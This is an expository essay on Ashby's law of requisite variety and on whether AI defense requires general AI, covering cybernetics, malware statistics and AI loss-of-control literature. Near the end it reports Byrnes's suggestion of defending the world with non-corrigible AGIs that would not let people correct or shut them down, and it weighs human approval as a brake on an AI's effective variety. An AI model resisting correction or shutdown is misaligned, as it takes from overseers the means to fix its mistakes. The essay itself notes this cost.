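# Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety and the Claim That AI Defense Needs General AI

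## Ashby's law of requisite variety: its terms, its proof and its limits

The law of requisite variety is a theorem of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published it in 1956. It sets a minimum on how many different responses a regulator needs to keep something steady when many different things can go wrong. If every change in the threat calls for a change in the response, a regulator with too few responses cannot counter every threat, however well it chooses its responses.

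Some people apply the law to artificial intelligence. They argue that AI will widen the range of moves open to attackers so far that only AI of equal range can answer them, so defenders will need general AI. General AI can do competent work across most cognitive domains, including unfamiliar ones. Narrow AI is built for one domain or task, however strong it is there; a chess program that beats every human player is narrow. AI defense means protecting people, computer systems and institutions against attacks that humans carry out with the help of AI or that a hostile AI carries out itself. Because the argument relies on Ashby's proof, this section begins with what he proved and under which conditions.

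Ashby came to cybernetics through medicine. Born in London in 1903, he took a degree in zoology at Cambridge, studied medicine at St Bartholomew's Hospital and then spent three decades in psychiatric posts, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903 - 1972*. In 1946 and 1947 he invented the homeostat, a self-correcting electronic machine that modelled the brain's capacity to adapt. He also helped to found the Ratio Club, where British cybernetics enthusiasts met over dinner between 1949 and 1955. His *Autobiography* (1972) lists him as director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, from 1947 to 1959, with a fellowship at Stanford in 1955–56. The law dates from that period. In 1961 he moved to the University of Illinois as a professor of biophysics and electrical engineering, where he stayed until he retired in 1970. He died in November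 1972.

### The terms

Ashby was concerned with survival, which he defined in a way that suits attack and defense as well as biology. A mouse running from a cat, for example, can be in many states that count as living: its head may point this way or that, it may be warmer or cooler, and it may have two ears or one. Other states, such as being in four pieces, do not count. The mouse survives if it is in one of the living states after the cat's attack. The essential variables are the quantities that determine whether a state counts as living, and the acceptable set is the set of outcomes that count as survival. A mouse that escapes with one ear is still in the acceptable set. Anyone applying the scheme has to decide in advance which losses are tolerable.

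Ashby's plainest example is a water-bath with a thermostat. The essential variable is the water's temperature, and the acceptable set is the range from 36 to 37 °C. A disturbance is any event that would push the temperature out of that range if nothing responded to it, such as added cold water, a cold draught over the surface, or a cold object lowered into the bath. The regulator is whatever responds to disturbances to keep the temperature in that range, here the thermostat and its heater. Its responses are its possible settings. In AI defense, the disturbance is usually an attack and the regulator is the defender. The acceptable set might be "the hospital's records stay available and private" or "nobody in the building catches the disease".

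The last piece is the outcome table, which gives the result of every pairing of a disturbance with a response. It stands for everything the regulator has to take as given, such as the volume of the water, the power of the heater and the physics of heat loss. Ashby did not fill in a table for the water-bath, but one with invented temperatures (in °C) could look like this:

| | Heater low | Heater medium | Heater high |
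|---|---|---|---|
| Still room | 36.5 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Cold draught | 34.5 | 36.5 | 38.5 |
| Cold object in the water | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.5 |

A thermostat holds water at 36.5 °C all day by setting the heater to low when the room is still, medium when there is a draught and high when there is a cold object. If the heater sticks on low, the water reaches a different temperature under each of these three disturbances, and two of those temperatures are too cold.

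Ashby proposed to judge a regulator by how little its results reveal about the disturbances it faced. He imagined a buyer who tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares the temperature records. One record varies, and the buyer could work out from it when the cold arrived. The other is flat, so the buyer could learn nothing from it about what had happened to the bath, and chooses that bath. An air-conditioner passes the same test if a person in the room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like outside. For Ashby, regulation means stopping the variation in the disturbances before it reaches the essential variables. A tortoise's shell does this with a fixed structure that works the same way whatever the attack, while a fencer's parry does it by active defense, which depends on seeing the thrust. The theorem in its basic form is about active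 defense.

Ashby measured how much variation gets through with a quantity he called variety, the number of distinguishable elements in a set. The row of letters c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a is twelve letters long and has a variety of three. A semaphore signaller who can put each of two arms in any of eight positions can make 64 combinations. A distant observer cannot tell the left arm from the right, so "one up, one down" looks the same whichever arm is up, and the variety for that observer is 36. Ashby concluded that variety depends on the observer's ability to discriminate as well as on the set, and so is not an intrinsic property of the set.

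A single event has no variety of its own. Ashby illustrated this with two prisoners of war whose wives each receive the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoners choose between "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". The other permits only "I am well", which therefore means no more than "I am alive". The first wife learns more from the same words because her husband could have sent a different message. By the same reasoning, an attacker's variety depends on the set of attacks that could have arrived, so nobody can find it by studying only the one that did.

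Variety is often easier to state as a logarithm to base 2, measured in bits, because combined varieties then add instead of multiplying. A set of two has a variety of 1 bit, a set of eight has 3 bits, and a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits. A set whose members are all alike has a variety of one as a count, or zero bits. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but not their sexes, while his wife can tell the sexes apart but not the breeds. He distinguishes 3 bits and she distinguishes 1, so together they distinguish 4 bits, or sixteen classes of chick.

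### The table game

Ashby then put biology aside and described a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). Both can see a table. D moves first and picks a row. R sees which row D has picked, and then picks a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is the letter R was aiming for, say *a*. The first table is this one:

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
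|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering D's 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. The outcome is then always *a*, so someone who saw only the outcomes could not tell what D had played. R has complete control on this table, because it could also hold the outcome at *b*, by answering 1, 2 and 3 with α, γ and β, or at *c*, by answering with γ, β and α.

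Ashby's next table has five rows and four columns, and whether R can win depends on the target. Every row contains an *a*, so R can always get *a*. Some rows have no *b*, so if *b* is the target, D can win by picking one of those. The letter *c* doesn't appear in the table, so R can never get it. One column has *a* in four of its five places, so if D never played the fifth row, R could get *a* by choosing that column every time, without looking at D's moves.

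Ashby thought such repeats in a table's columns made R's task too easy to be interesting, and little can be proved about tables if their arrangement is unrestricted. So he considered only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. On such a table, if R keeps to one response, every change in D's move changes the outcome. To keep the outcome the same, R has to watch D and change its response whenever D changes its move.

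### The proof

Ashby's example for the proof has nine rows and three columns. His third column, γ, stands first here, so that the letter *k* runs down the diagonal of the first three rows:

| D's move | R plays γ | R plays α | R plays β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
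| 9 | h | l | n |

Letters repeat within rows and across columns, but the nine letters in any one column are all different. R now has to write down a strategy that gives one response to each of D's nine possible moves ("if 1, then γ; if 2, then α; if 3, then β", and so on to 9), and so picks one letter from each row. If D uses every row at least once over a long run of plays, those nine picks are exactly the outcomes that will occur. The question is how few different letters they can include.

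Suppose R has no target and tries only to keep the number of different letters small. R starts in row 1 and picks *k*, in column γ. That column has no other *k*, so R must switch columns to get *k* again in row 2. Column α has a *k* in row 2, and the remaining column, β, happens to have one in row 3, so R can hold D to a single outcome over three rows. In row 4, R has to accept a new letter because each of the three columns has only one *k*. However R plays, a letter can serve for at most three rows, once per column, before R needs another.

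There are nine rows and each outcome can cover at most three of them, so every strategy for R produces at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. By the same argument, in any table with *r* rows, *c* columns and no repeats within a column, R's strategy lets through at least *r*/*c* different outcomes, rounded up to a whole number. If R has only one response, all of D's variety passes into the outcomes. Two responses can cut it to a half at best, and three to a third.

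In bits the division becomes a subtraction. Write V_D for the variety of the disturbances, V_R for the variety of the regulator's responses and V_O for the variety of the outcomes, all as logarithms to base 2. Then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

and this is the law of requisite variety. In the example V_D is 3.17 bits, V_R is 1.585 bits and the outcomes keep at least 1.585 bits, which is the logarithm of three. Every doubling of the number of responses can take at most one more bit off the outcomes. If the disturbances are fixed, the minimum comes down only when the regulator gets more responses, and Ashby put this in a phrase that people have repeated ever since: "variety can destroy variety."

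The proof requires that R know D's move before choosing a response and that no outcome occur twice in the same column. Ashby derives the subtraction under these conditions, so the argument about AI defense also depends on them.

For a regulator that must hold the outcome constant, V_O is zero and the formula gives V_R ≥ V_D, so it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Ashby's everyday example was a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and brightness. For all the negatives to be equally dense and sharp, the camera needs at least twenty settings. If three different outcomes are acceptable, the formula requires only three responses for nine disturbances, because each response can succeed against three of them. The bound depends as much on the number of acceptable outcomes as on the number of disturbances, so anyone who cites the law has to specify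 both.

Ashby pointed out that a row in his game may be as complicated as the case requires, so one row can represent several disturbances at once. A cyclist copes with traffic and gusts of wind, and each combination of the two is one row. For a railway signalman, a single disturbance is a whole pattern of trains approaching his section, a single response is a whole pattern of signals and points, and the acceptable set includes "no collision" and probably other conditions. If the system's initial state matters, the rows can include it. The acceptable set can also have several clauses. A thermostat may have to keep the water between 36 and 37 °C and, after a jolt of ten degrees, bring it back within a minute.

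The scheme does cover all these cases, but the tables become very long. Ten independent dangers, each present or absent, make 1,024 combined disturbances, or 10 bits. Ashby also warned that it takes some care to decide which part of a real system is the disturbance, which is the regulator and which belongs to the table. The theorem doesn't specify how to make this choice, and an analyst who draws the boundaries badly may have to redraw them and start again.

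### What the theorem leaves open

The law sets a necessary condition for regulation and not a sufficient one. Enough responses make success possible as far as the arithmetic is concerned, and the table may still rule it out. Ashby acknowledged in passing that his minimum assumes that everything falls as favourably as it can. On his own nine-row table it does not. Row 4 offers R nothing but *b*. Row 5 offers *c* or *q*, row 1 offers *f* or *k*, row 6 offers *h* or *m*, and row 7 offers *j* or *d*. No letter appears in more than one of these five rows, so R has to accept at least five different outcomes, against a theoretical minimum of three. (Five is attainable, with *k*, *b*, *c*, *h* and *j*.)

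A more extreme example is a table with three disturbances, three responses and nine different outcomes. R has exactly the variety that the formula requires for perfect regulation, but no two of D's moves share an outcome, so no strategy lets R hold the outcome constant. For a defender, this means that a shortage of responses can prove a defense inadequate, but having many responses does not by itself prove it adequate.

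The formula also depends only on the number of responses, not on how good they are. In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler is expecting one of three possible guests. Mr A will drink sherry or wine, Mrs B will drink gin or brandy, and Mr C will drink sherry, brandy or red wine. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry, so he can serve any of them, with sherry for either man and gin for Mrs B. If he had rum and beer instead of the gin and sherry, he would still have a variety of three drinks, but none that any of the guests would accept. Adding a fourth drink that none of them wanted would increase the variety without helping him.

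The same is true of defenders' options. A security team with a hundred procedures, ninety of which do nothing against the intrusions it faces, has a variety of a hundred in its handbook and about ten in practice. The number of responses is an upper bound, and can be a very loose one, on what the regulator can contribute. It also doesn't show whether the regulator will choose well. Ashby's proof is about the best that any regulator R could do, so it leaves out errors such as misreading the table or picking the wrong column in haste.

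V_O counts the different outcomes, regardless of whether they are good or bad. In the first, three-by-three table, R can hold the outcome at *c* as steadily as at *a*. If *c* stands for the destruction of the thing R is supposed to protect, R's regulation is perfect by the formula but worthless. A power station that every attack wrecks in the same way has an outcome variety of one, or zero bits. So does a mouse that the cat always eats, if the observer counts every death as the same outcome.

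Ashby named two things that people want from a thermostat: that it keep the temperature within close limits, and that those limits be the desired ones. His law covers only the first. The set of acceptable outcomes must be specified separately, before regulation can start, and Ashby observed that it differs from case to case, since a cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet. Lowering V_O is therefore not enough for a defender; the remaining outcomes must also lie inside the acceptable set. Variation within that set does no harm, so a regulator wastes any responses it uses to suppress it.

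Another limit is that counting rows ignores how often disturbances occur. In the table with nine rows and three columns, a daily draught and a once-in-a-century flood each take up one row and count equally. Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, which accounts for frequency and connects the law to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991), a reprint of a 1958 paper, Ashby recalled that he saw this connection only after he had found the law.

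### A theorem about tables

Ashby's law declares certain events impossible, and he held that no experiment could refute it. The impossibility comes from the ways anyone can arrange letters in a rectangular table, not from the properties of matter, machines or brains. He compared the law with the "theorem" that four objects can form a square and three cannot. Someone who states it in the form "no machine can …" therefore need not worry that a new device or electronic circuit will refute it.

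No observation can overturn the law, so no advance in AI will let a defender or anybody else beat the bound on a table that meets the conditions. More important for the argument about general AI, the law for the same reason contains no information about how many kinds of attack AI makes possible, which responses work against them, or whether one response can meet several attacks. Experiments, in Ashby's words, "can only provide such tables." Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about the world from the law has to supply a table, which can be doubted like any other empirical claim.

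Ashby's application of his law to dictators shows how much the result depends on how the table is drawn up. He asked how far a dictator can control a country, and noted the common opinion that Hitler's control over Germany was total. By the law, he wrote, Hitler's power of regulation amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the future would have to test whether this was true, and that the statement's chief virtue for the time being was that it was exact. The part that needs testing is the assumption that the regulator was one man, with one man's range of responses, not the theorem itself. An analyst who counts the ministries and the police as part of the regulator would get a different result from the same law.

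Critics have seen it as a weakness that experiments cannot refute the law. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". He argued that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of contrary cases and may lead engineers to overlook good options when they design controllers. He still accepted that it offers one strategy among others for certain control problems. By contrast, the online notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, last updated in April 2025, calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences.

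Ashby and Dewhurst disagree less about the logic than it seems. Every theorem is a tautology in the sense that its premises already contain its conclusion, and Ashby conceded this about his own law when he compared it to a fact about squares. He also thought the law's elementary forms were almost too obvious to state, and expected it to be useful in very large systems, where intuition fails. Dewhurst's practical warning is the more important part of his criticism, because it concerns what happens when people apply the law to cases that do not meet its conditions.

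When the journal *Emergence: Complexity and Organization* reprinted Ashby (1968), *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety*, its introduction complained that many references to the law have only a tenuous connection with what Ashby wrote, or "distort his notion altogether". The most common distortion is probably the claim that a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn state in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, that this stronger version of the law "does not hold in general", because it leaves out the variety that a system absorbs without any response. Ashby had already allowed for this with a repetition factor, *k*, the number of different disturbances that lead to the same outcome while the response stays the same.

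Heylighen and Joslyn's counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. It can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet it copes with most of the dangers and opportunities in its surroundings, which are of far more than two kinds. The slogan implies that it should die. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bacterium's outcome table breaks the rule against repeats. A dozen different poisons all require the same response, moving about more until the poison is behind it, and all lead to the same outcome, in which the bacterium is alive somewhere else.

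Heylighen and Joslyn nevertheless draw broad practical advice from the law: a system should always try to maximise its own variety, because the perturbations it may meet are unlimited in variety. The demand for general AI in defense rests on similar reasoning. Heylighen and Joslyn's own example of a bacterium gives a reason for caution. However many disturbances there are, a regulator needs only a few responses if few of the differences between the disturbances affect what it should do.

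## The argument that defenders need general AI, premise by premise

People who want general AI for defense assume that attacks differ from one another in more important ways than the dangers a bacterium meets. They expect AI to give attackers a great many kinds of attack, most of which will need an answer of their own, and they doubt that people or specialised programs have enough answers. With its unspoken steps written in, the argument runs as follows:

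1. Attackers who have general AI can mount attacks of very many kinds, some of which nobody has foreseen.
2. Defenders can tell these attacks apart in time to respond to each one.
3. Only general AI commands enough different responses.
4. Nothing but a matching response can absorb the variety of the attacks.

Therefore defenders need general AI.

This version is reconstructed from pieces by different writers. Writers who use the law this way usually say that AI will make attacks more varied and that only a system with a similar range can cope. They usually leave out premises 2 and 4, although the argument needs both. Premise 2 corresponds to Ashby's condition that R sees D's move before making its own, and premise 4 to his rule against repeats within a column.

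Ashby's law connects the premises by setting a minimum number of responses. Suppose a defender faces 1,024 kinds of attack (10 bits) and can accept four different outcomes (2 bits). Under Ashby's conditions, the defender needs at least 256 responses (8 bits). If AI raises the number of kinds of attack to about a million (20 bits), the minimum rises to about 262,000 responses (18 bits). No security team can write and rehearse that many procedures, so something would have to produce them on demand, and the argument gives that job to general AI. These figures are invented, but under the law the minimum number of responses doubles whenever the number of kinds of attack doubles, unless the defender accepts a wider range of outcomes.

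### The premises as terms in a formula

An extended form of the law has a separate term for each of the four premises. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, an online text on cybernetics, credits it to Arvid Aulin:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

H is entropy, which equals variety in bits when all possibilities are equally frequent. H(E), H(D) and H(R) replace V_O, V_D and V_R, the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses in Ashby's formula. H(R|D) is the regulator's uncertainty about which action to choose once a disturbance has arrived. It is zero if the regulator always knows what to do and equals H(R) if the regulator is completely ignorant. K is buffering, the variety the system absorbs without any response.

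With the 1,024 equally frequent attacks from the example, H(D) is 10 bits, and four imaginary defenders come out like this:

| Defender | Uncertainty about the right response | Variety of responses | Buffering | Least variety in the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has 256 responses and always knows which to use | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Has 256 responses and is often unsure | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 bits |
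| Has 256 responses and picks blindly | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 bits |
| Has one fixed response and strong buffering | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 bits |

The blind defender gains nothing from its 256 responses, since 10 bits still reach the outcomes, as they would if it had only one. The defender with a single response and strong buffering does as well as the one with 256 responses and perfect knowledge, because a bit of buffering offsets as much disturbance as a bit of response.

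Premise 1 makes H(D) large, and under premise 3 only general AI has a large enough H(R). Premise 2 sets the uncertainty to zero, and premise 4 sets K to zero. An argument that leaves premises 2 and 4 unstated still assumes those values. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* lists three ways to reduce the variety in the outcomes: more buffering, more variety of action and more knowledge. The formula also allows a fourth, reducing H(D) by making fewer kinds of attack possible.

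If defenders cannot recognise attacks in time, the minimum gets worse, so they still need at least as many responses as before, but they no longer have a reason to expect that more responses will help. A defender in that position who buys general AI may get thousands of responses that it cannot match to attacks, and might have done better to spend the money on sensors or buffering.

### What general AI would have to supply

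Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use the law in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they give four conditions for it. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals; have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; have requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counteract whatever gets in the way of a goal; and have subsystems whose goals agree well enough with the overall ones.

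Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. They hold that Ashby's law is about effective variety. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but the room still goes cold if its owner has set it never to run at full power, to save fuel. An army can have enough troops and guns and lose because it cannot move them to where the enemy attacks. Chin and colleagues also mention the Swiss air force, which in 2014 operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours.

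This distinction complicates the claim that only general AI has enough responses. A general AI might be able to patch software, reroute a power grid and help design a vaccine. But its effective variety will be much smaller if its owners require human approval for each action, if the law forbids it to touch other people's machines, or if its training makes it refuse most requests that involve hacking. An attacker's AI has fewer such limits. A defender with the same model as the attacker may therefore have far fewer usable responses, and might gain more by changing the rules for its existing tools than by getting a more general AI.

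Variety is also different from generality. A chess program has a reply for each of millions of positions, but it is still narrow. Ashby's formula sets a minimum number of responses, regardless of how many fields they come from, so getting from "very many responses" to "general AI" takes a further reason. The best reason is that some attacks will be new. Chin and colleagues point out that designers may not know all the variety of an environment in advance, and that a system prepared for a limited range of scenarios fails when an unexpected problem arises. A general system could work out a response to a problem that the designers of narrow tools had not anticipated, perhaps by combining knowledge from fields that no existing tool joins.

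The evidence that AI multiplies the kinds of attack is more mixed. Chin and colleagues argue that AI can raise the variety of the environment, in the extreme case beyond what any human system can handle. Courts receive fake evidence that is much easier to generate than to check. Low-quality papers overwhelm the people who moderate and review scientific work. They report that in one cyber-espionage operation, AI carried out a large share of the tactical work at request rates physically impossible for people.

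All of these examples are better evidence of volume and speed than of new kinds of attack. A thousand forged photographs in a thousand lawsuits are, for most purposes, one kind of attack, and a cheaper way to authenticate photographs would work against all of them. Chin and colleagues count volume as variety, along with force, speed and reach. One of their examples is a missile defense that can shoot down any one missile but not a thousand at once. Ashby's measure is narrower because it counts only distinguishable moves. A thousand identical missiles require a thousand interceptors of the same type, and a defender who runs out has a problem of money and production that general AI would solve only indirectly.

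General AI can even leave an organisation with less variety than it had. Klarna, a payments company, reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human staff. Klarna cut its workforce, but according to Chin and colleagues, service then got much worse, especially on unusual cases, and the company started hiring again. A customer-service assistant from 2024 is poor evidence of what current models can do. But Klarna had mistaken speed on common cases for the ability to handle all cases, and a defender who fears unforeseen attacks cares most about uncommon cases.

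Chin and colleagues propose modest remedies for a shortage of variety. They advise organisations to give AI responsibility in small, reversible steps and to withdraw it from any task it does worse than whatever it replaced. They leave situations in which others react to one's actions for further work. Defense against an intelligent attacker is always such a situation, so their framework can support the argument for general AI only up to the point where the attacker reacts.

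### The law in computer security

Security researchers took up Ashby's ideas before general AI was available to recommend. In *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013) reported that they had found no earlier academic work applying cybernetic concepts to cyber security. They wanted to break what they called the cyber cycle, in which attackers scan a network, find a flaw and exploit it. Defenders then detect the intrusion, clean up and write a patch, and the attackers scan again.

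Adams and colleagues use a shopping kiosk as their example. In the simplest model, the kiosk is either clean or infected, and the defender needs only to reboot it whenever it misbehaves. That works until an attacker installs malware that survives a reboot. The defender then needs another response, and the next attack may require yet another. They conclude that as systems become more complex, the regulator's variety must grow without limit. They also say that the law requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as the system, which is the stronger version of the law that Heylighen and Joslyn reject. Adams and colleagues argue that every regulator falls short of this requirement because some vulnerability always remains unknown.

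They agree with the argument for general AI up to this point, but disagree about whether defenders can recognise attacks in time. They call any defense that detects first and mitigates afterwards "inherently unstable", because some attacks will go unnoticed and the damage from others will take too long to repair. In a breach of Apple's developer centers, detection took three days and repairs took more than a week. They also work through an exercise of Ashby's in which a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can send him a total of 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of what he would need to follow the enemy completely. However many moves his own army could make, he would have to choose among them without most of the information he needed.

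Adams and colleagues also don't accept that only a response can absorb variety. They call the alternative constrained variety and illustrate it with a sequence of ten digits, each from 1 to 4. There are 1,048,576 such sequences, or 20 bits. If neighbouring digits may not differ by more than one, only 21,892 sequences remain, or 14.4 bits. The rule removes 5.6 bits before any response. Firewalls, access controls and content filters work in a similar way on a network. Adams and colleagues admit that such constraints leave gaps. They cite the Stuxnet worm and the WikiLeaks disclosures, where isolating a network from the internet did not protect it because its users' behaviour still left a way in or out.

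Their own proposal uses the law against the attacker. If a system keeps changing its keys, addresses and configuration, the attacker has to deal with the changes and may run out of ways to do so before the defender does. They argue that every part of the system should change where possible, because changing only the outer layer is not enough. In 2011 intruders broke into a company that supplied login tokens. The tokens' random codes kept changing, but the intruders got in through the parts of the company's systems that stayed the same, and replacing the tokens cost the company millions.

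Adams and colleagues thus start from the same law and the same endless supply of attacks, but recommend constraint and constant change. They wrote too early to consider general AI as an alternative, so their conclusion is not a judgment against it. But they reject one of the argument's two usually unstated premises and qualify the other, which shows how much the argument depends on them.

### Who controls the defender's AI

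In most discussions that connect the law with AI, the regulator is a human. *The Queen's Dilemma*, an online essay on human control of AI, takes the law to suggest "fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". Here the AI produces the disturbances, and the worry is that human overseers cannot take in and send out information fast enough to respond. In the argument about defense, the regulator is also an AI, so one AI produces the disturbances and another responds to them.

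The two uses of the law are hard to reconcile. If people cannot control a system that has more variety than they do, they cannot control such an AI whether it defends or attacks them. A defender who acquires general AI may therefore acquire a new source of disturbances. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI and that the best people can achieve is safer AI, not complete safety. He concentrates on the hardest case, a self-improving superintelligence, because whoever could solve it could also handle the easier ones. His example of an easy case is a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, which people can control completely because they can check its source code.

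Yampolskiy's conclusion does not rule out defensive AI, because a defender can tolerate less than complete control. But it does favor narrow tools, because people can check them more thoroughly, an advantage that Ashby's formula leaves out. Chin and colleagues describe a related trade-off between variety and alignment, meaning agreement between the goals of a system and those of its parts. A delivery company that let its drivers do whatever they thought best would help them cope with surprises, but would also give them more ways to work against the company. Rules that keep them in line reduce their effective variety. A defender who wants an AI with enough responses to meet any attack faces the same trade-off, with more at stake.

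*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion without counting responses. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI, usually of at least human ability. Byrnes asks whether powerful, well-behaved AGIs could protect the world from ones that have escaped control, and he thinks they would fail in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs, and resources may run short. The defenders may also have to prevent bad AGIs from being created. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

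This position is strongest when both sides have equally capable AI. The attacker can choose the time and the weakest target, steal what it needs and ignore borders. The defender has to protect many targets at once, obey the law, and persuade people to pay for precautions against something that has not happened yet. The defender could therefore still lose. If Byrnes is right, general AI could be necessary for defense but far from sufficient.

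Byrnes thinks the measures that might work include forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, and defending the world with friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that they would not let people correct them or shut them down. In Aulin's formula, preventing AGI reduces the variety of the disturbances, and it could work without any AGI on the defenders' side. Using a non-corrigible AGI takes the argument for general AI to its limit. Human approval reduces effective variety, and a non-corrigible AGI removes it, but people then also lose the means to correct a mistake. Byrnes's case rests on judgements about how likely various scenarios are, and someone who thinks that defense has the advantage in most domains can reject it without making a logical error.

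### Every defender, or some defender somewhere

The conclusion "defenders need general AI" can mean two things. The strong claim is that every defender, including each hospital, bank, water company and household, must have its own general AI or lose to attackers who do. The weak claim is that some defenders need it somewhere. Chin and colleagues insist that anyone who asks whether control exists must say whose control and at what level. Asking who needs general AI, and at what level, separates the two claims in the same way.

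The strong claim requires all four premises to hold for every defender, so one exception refutes it. A small water company might be an exception if its staff can disconnect the control computers and work the pumps by hand. If its acceptable set is every outcome in which clean water keeps flowing, that one response may work against almost every intrusion into its software, however inventive the intruder's AI is. The company may still be vulnerable to poison in the reservoir or a bribed employee, but a general AI in its control room would not obviously help with either.

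The strong claim also raises a problem for defenders as a group. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, in late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market for large language models that businesses use through a programming interface. If every defender accepted the strong claim and bought general AI from those few suppliers, each might gain responses while the group lost variety, because the defenders would share blind spots and an attack that fooled one would have a good chance of fooling the others.

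The weak claim is hard to refute because it needs only one defender for whom all the premises hold. One plausible candidate is a national agency that must respond to unfamiliar attacks on computers, power supplies and public health at the same time. Another, if "somewhere" is read loosely, is a laboratory that uses general AI only to design defenses, which other people then install and run without it. A reader can accept the weak claim without agreeing that any hospital should have a general AI, or that any such system should act without human approval.

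The two claims lead to very different policies. If the strong claim is true, governments have reason to get general AI to every defender quickly, and restrictions on access leave people exposed. If only the weak claim is true, a few institutions could hold general AI under close supervision while most defenders relied on simpler tools. The difference between the claims shrinks if a successful attack in one domain, such as an engineered pandemic, would be enough for a catastrophe. Good protection elsewhere would then not make up for weak protection in that domain, so every domain would need an adequate defense, and somebody would have to look for attacks that fall between domains.

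## Which differences between attacks count

The argument's first premise, that attackers with general AI can mount very many kinds of attack, has no definite meaning until someone specifies what makes two attacks different. Variety depends on the observer. In Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a distant observer who cannot tell a semaphore signaller's two arms apart distinguishes fewer signals than one who can.

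That observer counts fewer positions because he cannot see more, but other observers count fewer states because a finer count would not help them. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, describes a thermostat with a scale marked from 0 to 100 °C. A Fahrenheit scale would divide the same range into 180 degrees, but this would add no states that matter for control. The thermostat can only switch the heater on or off, so the only relevant states are "above the set temperature" and "below it". Berrisford also imagines two people who look after the same lake. One keeps the water at the right height and counts levels and flows, while the other keeps several species in balance and counts their populations.

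Someone who says that attacks are endlessly varied could be counting them in at least three ways. If they count by form, any difference in the bytes of a file or the wording of an email makes a new attack. If they count by route, two attacks differ when the intruder uses different methods to get in or move around inside. If they count by response, two attacks differ only when the defender has to respond differently. The defender's burden depends only on the count by response, because Ashby's law sets a minimum number of responses, and an attack that an existing response already handles doesn't raise that minimum. For example, Ashby's butler could manage with two drinks even though he expected any of three guests.

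### Malware counted three ways

Antivirus programs have long recognised malware by signatures, which are patterns that identify a known malicious file. The strictest kind is a fingerprint computed from the whole file, and it changes if a single byte changes. An attacker who adds eight meaningless bytes to the end of a malicious program can fill them in about 18 quintillion ways (2⁶⁴) without altering what the program does. Here is how three versions of one such program, which encrypts a victim's documents and demands a ransom, fare against three responses:

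| Attack | Block fingerprint 1 | Block fingerprint 2 | Stop any program that starts encrypting documents in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | safe | documents lost | safe |
| Same file, one byte changed | documents lost | safe | safe |
| Same file, another byte changed | documents lost | documents lost | safe |

A defender who matches fingerprints faces three attacks and needs a third fingerprint to catch the last one, but the same three count as one attack for a defender who watches what programs do. Most real signatures fall between these extremes because antivirus companies write them loosely enough to catch many versions of a file.

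Kaspersky, an antivirus company, detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, 7% more than in 2024, according to The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*. AV-TEST, a testing institute, estimates in *Malware* that there are over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Either figure comes to more than 160 million a year, or about 27 bits of variety.

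Analysts sort these files into families, groups of programs that share an origin and most of their code. SecurityWeek reported that Google's Threat Intelligence Group identified 714 new families in 2025, up from 632 in 2024. Specifying one of the 714 takes about 9.5 bits. Many families do the same job, and five jobs account for about three-quarters of the families in the 2025 investigations behind Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Of those families, 36% were backdoors (which keep a hidden way into a system), 11% downloaders, 10% ransomware, 10% droppers (which install other malware), and 9% credential stealers.

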